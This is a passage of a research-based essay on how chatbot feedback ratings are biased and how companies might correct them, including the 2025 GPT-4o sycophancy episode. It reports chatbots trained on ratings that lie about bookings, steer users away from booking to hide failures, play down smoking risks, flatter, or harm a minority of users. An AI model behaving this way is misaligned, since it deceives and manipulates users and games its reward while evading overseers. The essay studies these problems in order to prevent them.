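Adding safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This tactic also avoided admitting a failure and was harder to detect.

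Another setting shows that waiting to collect ratings until after the user has acted isn't enough. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot again after making their choice. The researchers had programmed those who went ahead to enjoy it, which could raise their later ratings, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but the timing problem also applies to real users, because a rating given an hour after someone's first cigarette reflects the pleasure but not any later illness.

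The experiment used only simulated users, who were designed to be easy to exploit, so it shows what training can do with such ratings but not how often real people give them. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and longer conversations of up to ten steps made training too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than short ones. Better training methods could remove that limit. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs ratings only to rank replies, partly because of the danger of such exploitation.

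Later work has varied who gives the feedback. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that models can become misaligned when they compete for audiences. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can get worse as developers keep updating it, even if the feedback doesn't reward bad behavior. In one of its experiments, the simulated users are designed to be harmless. All of them accept refusals, and one type gives only general praise. If this result holds for real users, removing malicious or vulnerable raters from the data would not be enough to prevent this decline.

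### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

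Some of this account concerns OpenAI's own work, which the company was in a position to know about. Besides adding the reward signal based on thumbs ratings, it had changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Its usual tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release because of the good results with users.

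It is less certain why the model became so sycophantic. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

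OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, was more definite. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that this had made the model overly supportive but disingenuous. It promised to change how it used feedback, so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

"Short-term" here could mean that users gave ratings before they knew whether the advice was good, or that they rated single answers when the harm built up over many. OpenAI published nothing on when users gave the ratings, how many came after arguments or farewells, or whether the same users later changed their minds. The case therefore supports the general worry about immediate approval, but it can't show how much the timing of the ratings contributed.

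The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune at the time, guessed that a flattering answer might win a single comparison even though constant flattery annoys people, which would explain why the tests went so well. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and badly in stores. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because the agreeable chatbot kept its lead in ratings throughout. GPT-4o's flattery may have been more blatant than that chatbot's, or the complaints may have come from a minority of users.

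Measuring users' behavior over a longer period might not have helped either. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the flattering version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it. Someone may return to a chatbot because it solved a problem or because nobody else agrees with them about their family. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but the user may still not know how the advice turned out.

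OpenAI has since repeated its aim without giving many details. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. The post did not specify a weight for long-term satisfaction or a waiting period, and it did not compare earlier and later ratings.

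That post also introduced a pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Counting a click on "This was helpful" as a rating would be a clear attribution error, since a user might press it only to stop chatting. OpenAI didn't say what it does with these clicks.

In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, who heads OpenAI's applications business, described a balance between what people say they want in the moment and what they want from AI over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the same tension as an obstacle to training models to promote users' well-being.

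### Is a later rating better?

Waiting to ask for a rating makes the most sense when the result arrives soon, the user can see it, and it depends mainly on the answer. Code is a good example, because the user can run it and see whether it works. Most advice about a quarrel or a career meets none of these conditions, and each unmet condition makes the later rating less informative.

The simplest problem with later ratings is that people forget. When Schimpf and colleagues asked for comments after two weeks, 19 percent of Leon's users who gave a usable comment mentioned that they had forgotten or lost track of their goals, compared with 29 percent in the control group. These people had set the goals themselves and were paid to take part, so an ordinary user is likely to remember even less about one answer among dozens. It helps to show users the old conversation again, as Gebreegziabher and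 colleagues did, but this can't bring back what they were feeling or trying to do.

Luck matters because people tend to judge a decision by its result. Once they know what happened, they also tend to think it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their participants' later ratings were more accurate or only reflected hindsight bias or changed expectations.

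Ordinary luck averages out over many ratings. If good advice works 70 percent of the time and poor advice 50 percent, and people rate only by the result, about 90 ratings of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. Rare disasters are harder to account for, because a thumbs-down counts the same whether the user lost ten minutes or a thesis. Suppose a chatbot tells students not to bother backing up their work. This saves 99 out of 100 students ten minutes, but the other one loses a thesis. Hindsight ratings would be 99 percent positive. If the advice to make a backup annoys 5 percent of students, it gets only 95 percent, and training would favor the reckless advice.

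Dropout can make a later survey look as good as an immediate one. Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 users like some advice at first, but only 70 percent still do a week later. If 40 percent of the satisfied users and 20 percent of the disappointed ones answer the follow-up, the company receives 280 positive and 60 negative ratings. That is 82 percent positive, so users seem to like the advice as much as they did at first.

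Disappointed users may not reply because they have stopped using the product. Google's more frustrated programmers were slightly more likely to stop. In the goal-setting trial, 93 of the 428 people who had properly completed the first session never came back, even though the study was paid. The people who returned and those who didn't had similar knowledge and use of AI, but Schimpf and colleagues don't report whether their first ratings differed. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, only about 2 percent of the fashion store's customers wrote a review, even with a reminder after two weeks.

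Harms that users never notice are the hardest to catch. Suppose 60 percent of users give an honest answer a thumbs-up and 90 percent give one to a comforting lie. If a fifth of the users who liked the lie discover it and switch to a thumbs-down, 72 percent still approve of it in hindsight. The honest answer gets the higher rating only if more than a third of them find out. This may be why, in Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

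Liang and colleagues found a case of this in their own method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it had adjustable racks, so the evaluator, who saw only how that choice turned out, couldn't tell that the customer could have saved $180. Giving evaluators the facts about every option would fix this in a simulated shop, but a person who follows advice to leave a partner can't find out how staying would have gone.

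Even if users remembered everything and were told all the relevant facts, someone would still have to decide how long to wait before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from rating too early shrinks exponentially as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each week matters 90 percent as much as the one before, a rating after two weeks can miss up to 73 percent of the consequences, and one after 20 weeks up to 11 percent. But after 20 weeks, most users will have forgotten the conversation, and the company will probably have replaced the model.

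## Ways to correct the distortion

A company can change how it asks for ratings or try to correct the ratings it already has. Changing the request is usually more effective, because it can produce information that no later calculation could recover. But it interrupts users, takes time and doesn't correct thumbs data already collected.

| Change to the request | What it addresses | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
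| Random conversations and moments | Selection by the service | Users who ignore the request |
| An immediate and a later question | Ratings given before the outcome | Forgetting, dropout, unnoticed harm |
| Follow-up of people who didn't answer | Selection by users | People who never answer |
| Separate questions about answer and mood | Attribution errors, some state effects | Moods that the chatbot caused |
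| No requests during a crisis | None of the four; it protects users | A gap in the data |

### Asking at random

Asking for feedback in randomly chosen conversations keeps a service from favoring successes or quarrels. In the earlier example, a pop-up that appeared only after completed tasks made a chatbot look 95 percent successful. If it had appeared in randomly chosen conversations, and satisfied and dissatisfied users had been equally willing to reply, the result would have been about 80 percent, the true figure. But random selection doesn't correct for differences in who replies. If dissatisfied users had been five times as likely to answer, the result would have been 44 percent, the same as with the thumb button.

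Asking for feedback at random times, as in experience sampling, should reach users in each mood about as often as that mood occurs in ordinary use. Mood will still affect the answers, since some users will be angry when the question appears.

The company also has to decide whether to pick answers or conversations at random. Suppose a service has 9,000 conversations with 2 answers each and 1,000 conversations with 18 each. Both groups contain 18,000 answers, so if the service picks answers at random, half of its requests go to the longest tenth of conversations. Google's programmers had longer conversations when they were frustrated, so picking answers at random would make the typical conversation look worse than it was.

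The service doesn't know in advance how long a conversation will last, so it can't pick one answer from each conversation. It could instead show the question with a 5 percent chance after each answer, until it has asked once. The overall chance of the question appearing is then 5 percent after the first answer but only 3.2 percent after the tenth, because the service may already have asked. The company can correct for this difference if it records the probability for each answer.

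A company that records the probability of each feedback request can also ask more often where it most needs information, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain a refusal. The company asks for a rating in 40 percent of those (200) and in 2 percent of the others (190), and we assume everyone replies. If 60 people are satisfied after a refusal and 160 are satisfied in the other conversations, the unweighted satisfaction rate is 56 percent. The company then counts each reply after a refusal as 2.5 conversations (1/0.4) and every other reply as 50 (1/0.02). The corrected estimate is 150 + 8,000 = 8,150 conversations with a satisfied user, or 81.5 percent.

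Weighting responses to correct for who gets asked requires knowing each user's chance of being asked. Claude Code's setting for how often its session question appears provides part of that information. But Anthropic allows users to set the probability to 0, and weighting can't make up for the missing responses of users who are never asked.

The main drawback of random requests is that they sometimes interrupt people at a bad moment, so a company can't make many of them. Microsoft mentions asking groups of users in rotation, which would spread the burden.

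A small random sample can be more accurate than a large volunteered one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compares two surveys that estimated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. One used a non-random sample with a median of 25,000 respondents, while the other had about 2,700 respondents and a more careful design. Compared with official vaccination records, the large survey was wrong by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting, and the small one by 14. An error of 14 points would still be far too large for comparing two versions of a chatbot.

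### Asking again later

Asking the same person for feedback right after a conversation and again later shows how often people change their minds. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did this over about two days, and Schimpf and colleagues over two weeks. Asking twice takes longer than simulating the outcome, which Liang and colleagues did, but it measures what happened to real people.

The first rating also helps correct for dropout. In the earlier example, satisfaction among 1,000 users fell from 80 to 70 percent in a week, but 82 percent of the later ratings were positive. This happened because 40 percent of satisfied users replied, but only 20 percent of disappointed users did.

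Suppose everyone gave a first rating, and the 200 users who disliked the advice at first never changed their minds. Among those who liked it at first, 280 give positive replies to the follow-up and 20 give negative ones, so 93 percent seem to still like it. Since the company knows that this group made up 80 percent of all users, it can estimate overall satisfaction as 0.8 × 93, or about 75 percent. That is much closer to the true 70 percent than the earlier 82 percent was. The estimate is still too high because users who had turned against the advice were less likely to reply, and their first ratings don't identify them.

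The first question may influence the second answer. Someone who has called the advice helpful may want to stay consistent, or may pay more attention to whether it works. A company could check this by asking some randomly chosen users both times and others only later. The company would also have to keep the user linked to the conversation until the second question, which raises more privacy concerns than a single thumb rating.

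### Following up people who didn't answer

Most users will ignore a request for feedback. A company can learn something about them by encouraging a random sample of users to reply, for example by offering a small credit. Suppose 10 percent of users reply without a credit, and 80 percent of those are satisfied. When offered a credit, 20 percent reply, and 70 percent of those are satisfied. If the credit doesn't change anybody's rating, only 60 percent of the extra people who reply are satisfied.

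*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the differences between early and late respondents as a guide to how late respondents differ from people who never respond. By similar reasoning, if late respondents are less satisfied than early ones, people who never respond may be less satisfied still.

Such reasoning can go badly wrong. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) compared a survey's results with official records that also covered people who didn't take part. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the COVID-19 lockdown, and randomly varied how much it paid them. Higher payments persuaded more people to answer, but these extra respondents were even less like the non-respondents than the people who answered for less money, so the higher response rate made the bias worse.

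Reminders changed the mix of respondents in the opposite direction. The researchers think this happened because some non-respondents had seen the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others had never noticed it. Payments mainly persuade people who have seen the request, and reminders can reach those who missed it. A method that treats all non-respondents as more extreme versions of late respondents can't account for both groups. Dutz and colleagues developed one that can, and its estimates were closer to the official figures.

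A chatbot company can record whether a feedback pop-up appeared on the screen and whether the user closed it. It could then study users who refused separately from users who left before they saw the pop-up.

Randomly varying the credit is also a simple test for bias. If groups offered different credits give different ratings, the credit changed either who replied or how they rated. A treat can change how people rate, since medical students gave better course evaluations when there were cookies in the room. Equal ratings wouldn't rule out bias, because the most dissatisfied people may not reply for either credit.

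### Asking about the answer and the mood

When a pop-up reads "Was this helpful?", users have to decide whether they are rating the last answer, the whole conversation or the product. Separate questions about the last answer and the conversation should reduce attribution errors, as long as people read them. Asking what was good about the conversation would also help, because users in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues felt better understood by an agreeable chatbot but didn't find its practical advice any better. However, each extra question will make some people give up.

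A company could also ask users about their mood. In the 1983 weather experiment, sunshine no longer affected reported life satisfaction once the interviewer had mentioned the weather, so a question about mood might help people set their mood aside when they give a rating. The evidence is weak, because large surveys did not find the weather effect. A question about anger might also remind people that they are angry. The company could test whether the mood question helps by putting it before the rating for half of its users and after the rating for the other half.

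Replies about mood are harder to use than to collect, because excluding angry users can remove most of the valid complaints. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 users well and fails the other 200, and 150 of those 200 get angry. If the company counts only the 850 calm users, it will find that 94 percent got a good answer, when the true figure is 80 percent. Adjusting the ratings statistically for mood can cause the same error.

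The company would have to adjust only for moods that the chatbot didn't cause. Asking users about their mood at the start of a conversation would measure those moods more accurately, but someone with an urgent question won't want to answer a survey first.

### Not asking people in crisis

A feedback pop-up in the middle of a conversation about suicide could do harm, and the response would be hard to interpret. Microsoft's guidance similarly warns that giving feedback may be dangerous or disruptive in some situations, such as driving. A company therefore has good reason to accept a gap in its data from such conversations.

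The gap has little effect on the overall average. If 200 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis and 80 percent of the other users are satisfied, overall satisfaction must be between 78.4 and 80.4 percent, whatever the 200 think. But the survey provides no information about the 200, who may be harmed most by a bad answer. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to harm 2 percent of its simulated users while treating the rest well.

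Leaving out crises can also distort comparisons between models. If one model lets more conversations turn into crises, the company will remove more of that model's worst conversations from the model's average. The company would need to count the feedback requests it withheld for each model to notice this. Software that detects crises will miss people who hide their distress, and may mistake a short story about suicide for a real emergency.

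Trained reviewers could judge a sample of conversations instead, if privacy rules allow it. They can spot dangerous advice, but they can't tell whether the person felt better the next day. Contacting people later, with their consent, would provide some of that information, though in the American crisis-line research only 35 percent of suicidal callers took part in the follow-up.

### Weighting the ratings

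When a company already has its ratings, the standard repair for a selection effect is inverse-probability weighting. It divides the number of ratings of each kind by the probability that such a user leaves one. In the example of 10,000 conversations, 1 percent of satisfied users and 5 percent of dissatisfied users pressed a thumb button, which produced 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. The calculation restores the original numbers:

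$$\frac{80}{0.01}=8{,}000\qquad\qquad\frac{100}{0.05}=2{,}000$$

Each thumbs-up stands for 100 conversations and each thumbs-down for 20, and the corrected positive share is 80 percent.

The method works only if every kind of user has some chance of leaving a rating, and very small chances make it unreliable. If one in 1,000 users of some kind leaves a rating, each rating counts for 1,000 users. A group of 4,000 such users will produce four ratings on average, but by luck it might produce two or seven, and the company would then count 2,000 or 7,000 users.

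The company also doesn't know the two response rates, which is a more basic problem. The same 180 ratings could have come from both groups responding at 1.8 percent, and weighting with that rate gives about 4,444 satisfied users instead of 8,000.

A company could use a small random survey to work out how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave feedback, if nearly everyone answered it. Suppose the survey finds that 80 percent of users are satisfied and 20 percent are dissatisfied. The company already knows that 0.8 percent of all conversations ended in a thumbs-up and 1 percent in a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate among satisfied users must then be 0.8/80, or 1 percent, and the thumbs-down rate among dissatisfied users must be 1/20, or 5 percent.

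The survey already gives the overall average, so the company doesn't need the thumbs for that. But the company may have far more thumbs than survey replies, and the thumbs cover more kinds of questions, which makes them useful for training a reward model. The company would have to repeat the survey when the buttons, the users or the model changed, since any of these can change the rates.

### Worst-case bounds

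A company that knows nothing about the users who gave no feedback can still work out the lowest and highest satisfaction rates that fit its data. From the thumb button alone, it knows that 80 users are satisfied and 100 are not. The other 9,820 could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied, so the true rate is between 0.8 and 99 percent.

A random sample does much better. If half of the people in it reply and 80 percent of the replies are positive, then 40 percent of the sample is known to be satisfied and 10 percent is known to be dissatisfied. Leaving aside sampling error, the true rate is between 40 and 90 percent. In general, if a share *ρ* of the people reply and a share *m* of the replies are positive, the true rate *p* satisfies

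$$m\rho\;\le\;p\;\le\;m\rho+(1-\rho)$$

The width of the range equals the share of people who didn't reply, no matter how many people the company asks. This makes it hard to compare models. To prove by this method that a model with 85 percent positive replies is better than one with 80 percent, the company would need replies from more than 95 percent of the people it asked about each model.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same reasoning to an American presidential poll. Pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4 percent) took part. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of about 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't take part, the estimate becomes 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

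Assumptions can narrow this range. If between 30 and 70 percent of the non-respondents preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If their support for Trump was between zero and 10 points lower than the respondents', the margin falls to 5.1 points. If a chatbot company had good evidence that 60 to 90 percent of the users who ignored its survey were satisfied, it could narrow the range from 40–90 percent to 70–85 percent. Reporting a range instead of a single corrected figure lets readers see how much of the result depends on the assumption.

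### Correcting by topic

Post-stratification corrects for groups of conversations that are rated too often or too rarely. The company divides its conversations into groups, calculates the share of ratings that are positive in each, and averages these shares, weighting each group by its number of conversations, rated or not.

Suppose 8,000 conversations are about coding, with 85 percent of users satisfied, and 2,000 are about law, with 60 percent satisfied. If 1 percent of coding users and 10 percent of law users leave a rating, the company receives 188 positive and 92 negative ratings, or 67 percent positive. Weighting each topic's satisfaction rate by its share of conversations gives the true rate, 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80 percent.

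This works because, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave one in both topics, as in the main example, 53 percent of coding ratings and 23 percent of law ratings are positive. Weighting by topic then gives 47 percent, only slightly better than the uncorrected 44 percent. Weighting by age, country or time of day would have the same weakness. In the Norwegian survey, some common weighting methods increased the bias.

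Morandi and Viswanathan used both conversation topics and outside knowledge about response rates. Their software sorts conversations by topic, then estimates each topic's satisfaction rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior (a judgment about which values are plausible) and updates it with the data. Estimates for topics with few ratings also use information from the other topics.

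The priors set the response rate of satisfied users at around 7 percent and made dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a wide margin around both figures. They included no information about the satisfaction rate. The table shows how many percentage points each of three estimates was from the true satisfaction rate of 62 percent.

| Dissatisfied users' maximum response rate relative to satisfied users' | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Bayesian method with priors |
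| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The Bayesian method's errors ranged from 4 to 13 points. The plain average's errors ranged from 25 to 43 points according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results include an error as low as 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction made the estimate less accurate, because its priors were built on a difference in response rates. When one group was 10 times as likely to respond as the other, four Bayesian versions without outside knowledge of this difference missed by 22 to 33 points, some too high and others too low.

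These results come from simulated selection bias, so they don't show that the method works on real thumbs data. The simulation also suited the priors unusually well, because its response rates averaged 7 percent before any boost for dissatisfaction, which is also where the prior was centered. At the 10-times setting, about 17 percent of the simulated conversations received a rating, while Google's programmers rated 0.6 percent of answers. The software also discarded almost half of the conversations because they didn't fit into a topic.

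Even under these conditions, the method left a lot of uncertainty. In the main test, its 95 percent range for satisfaction ran from 38 to 72 percent. Across 50 repetitions, the range always included the true value but was typically about 40 points wide.

To use the method, a company needs to know the response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the feedback counts by assuming that about half of all users are satisfied. In the main example, this would put the response rate at 1.6 percent for satisfied users and 2 percent for dissatisfied users. Weighting with these rates gives 80/0.016 = 5,000 satisfied users and 100/0.02 = 5,000 dissatisfied ones, which just reproduces the 50 percent the company assumed at the start.

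They reply that this isn't circular, since the priors are wide enough to allow for other satisfaction rates. Wide priors make the final range more realistic, but the feedback counts alone can't show which part of that range is right. Checking the estimate against a small set of human-judged conversations, which they also recommend, would provide that information.

### Methods from recommender systems

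Systems that recommend films, music or products also learn from ratings that people choose to give, and researchers have tested corrections for them on real data. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a simulation in which people mostly rated films they liked. One artificial system's predictions were off by an average of 0.10 stars, and another's by 0.03. On the rated films alone, these errors appeared to be 0.01 and 0.17, so the worse system looked better. Inverse-probability weighting recovered the true errors almost exactly, but the researchers knew the response rates in this simulation.

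Researchers also tested weighting on ratings from Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. They trained a system on more than 300,000 ratings that listeners had volunteered. To estimate how a listener's opinion of a song affected the chance of their rating it, they used 5 percent of a separate set of ratings, which listeners had given to randomly chosen songs. Weighting the volunteered ratings to correct for these differences cut the average error on the rest of the random-song ratings from 1.15 stars to 0.81.

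In another experiment, 290 people rated coats from a simulated online shop. This time the researchers estimated response rates from facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, without a random sample. The average error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that background facts are a poor substitute for knowing how opinions affect response rates.

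Music is also an easier case than chatbot advice. LaunchCast could ask any listener about any song, and people who rated the same song twice mostly gave similar ratings. A chatbot user normally judges an answer to their own question, in a situation that won't occur again. The sample was also limited because, according to Marlin and colleagues, the songs were random but the listeners had joined the study by clicking on a link.

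*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that random ratings are expensive, and uses a few of them to correct a system trained on many biased ones. *PUID* (2026) deals with hidden causes that affect both whether people rate and what they think. It describes methods that assume a limit on how wrong the estimated response rates can be, then train the system to do well in the worst case within that limit.

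Another approach is to fill in the missing ratings with a model's predictions. A doubly robust estimate combines this with weighting, and gets close to the truth with enough data if either the predictions or the response rates are right. Suppose a model predicts a 70 percent chance of satisfaction for each of the 10,000 conversations, or 7,000 satisfied users in total. Each thumbs-up shows that the prediction was 0.3 too low, and each thumbs-down that it was 0.7 too high. Weighting these errors by 100 and 20 gives

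$$7{,}000+80\times100\times0.3-100\times20\times0.7=8{,}000$$

Here the right weights have corrected for a poor prediction. If the predictions were perfect, there would be no errors to weight, so wrong response rates would do no harm. If both the predictions and the response rates are wrong, as they could easily be for thumbs data, the estimate can still be biased.

Companies could have a language model supply the missing ratings, but this doesn't always reduce the bias toward popular items. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), it made the evaluation favor popular items less for a collection of film ratings but more for a collection of book ratings, where most of the missing ratings were for popular titles.

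AI judges may also overlook things that users know better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found that AI judges often failed to prefer an answer that fixed a user's complaint over one that didn't. Using such judgments to fill in missing thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could remove some of the information that makes user ratings worth collecting.

### Why weighting can't repair moods or missing outcomes

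Weighting changes how much each rating counts, but it doesn't change the rating. If all 10,000 users in the main example rated their conversations, every rating would get a weight of 1. The result would be 80 percent, even if satisfaction in hindsight was only 70 percent.

Moods cause a similar problem. If angry people make up a fifth of all users but leave half of the ratings, weighting can reduce their influence to a fifth, but it can't show how they would have rated the same answers if they had been calm. The company could use calm users' ratings of similar answers as a stand-in, but it would have few of these for refusals of urgent requests, because few people are calm just after one. Weighting also can't move a thumbs-up from the chatbot's farewell to the earlier answer that the user was pleased with.

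A company could use pairs of immediate and later ratings to partly correct for missing outcomes. In the example with 1,000 users, the number of satisfied users fell from 800 to 700, so the company might multiply future thumbs-up counts by 700/800, or 0.875. If a new model gets 900 thumbs-up, the company would expect about 788 users to be satisfied a week later.

That forecast will be much too high if the new model earned its thumbs-up by making false promises. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings were related to customers' true interests for one chatbot but not for another. The company would therefore have to measure the conversion rate again for each model. Until then, it could limit the damage by giving thumbs a minor role in training, as Meta did.

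### Reward models that take account of context

Developers can leave the ratings as they are and train a reward model to learn how preferences depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does this for robots by separating people's lasting preferences from how much each feature matters at a given moment. For example, someone may always care more about safety than speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot.

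In tests with simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. In a separate study, 12 people taught it their own preferences. A chatbot's reward model could similarly learn that people give agreeableness more weight after an argument. *MiCRo* (2025) instead trains several sets of scores on ordinary choices between two answers and combines them based on the context.

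Simply giving a reward model more context may achieve little. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that received a user's earlier choices along with the answers to score. Reversing those choices, so that they described a person with the opposite tastes, left about 86 percent of the predictions unchanged.

Reward models can also react to a user's state in arbitrary ways. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions and three public reward models score the answers. They then added a description of the user and had the models score the same answers again. When the description was of an anxious, distressed person, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while the other two models' scores fell by 1.08 and 1.12.

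The two models that gave lower scores did almost the same when the description was of a driven, assertive person, so they may have been reacting to any description rather than to distress. The descriptions were artificial labels, and no real users in those states rated the answers, so the experiment can't establish which model was closest to what distressed people want.

Harry and colleagues argue that a reward model should give an answer the same score whoever receives it. That seems too strict, because they also argue that an anxious user may need reassurance before instructions. If so, an answer without reassurance is worse for that user and should get a lower score. The disagreement between reward models is more worrying, since a company could change how its chatbot treats distressed people just by switching from one to another.

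Even with an accurate model of context, the company has to choose which state of mind the reward model should reflect. In the earlier example, calm users chose the more accurate answer 62 percent of the time, and users who had just had an argument chose it 38 percent of the time. If the reward model scores answers according to the user's current state, the chatbot will learn to agree with people who have just been arguing. If the reward model scores every answer as a calm user would, the company is assuming that upset users would share that view once they calmed down. It can test this only by asking some of them again after they have done so.
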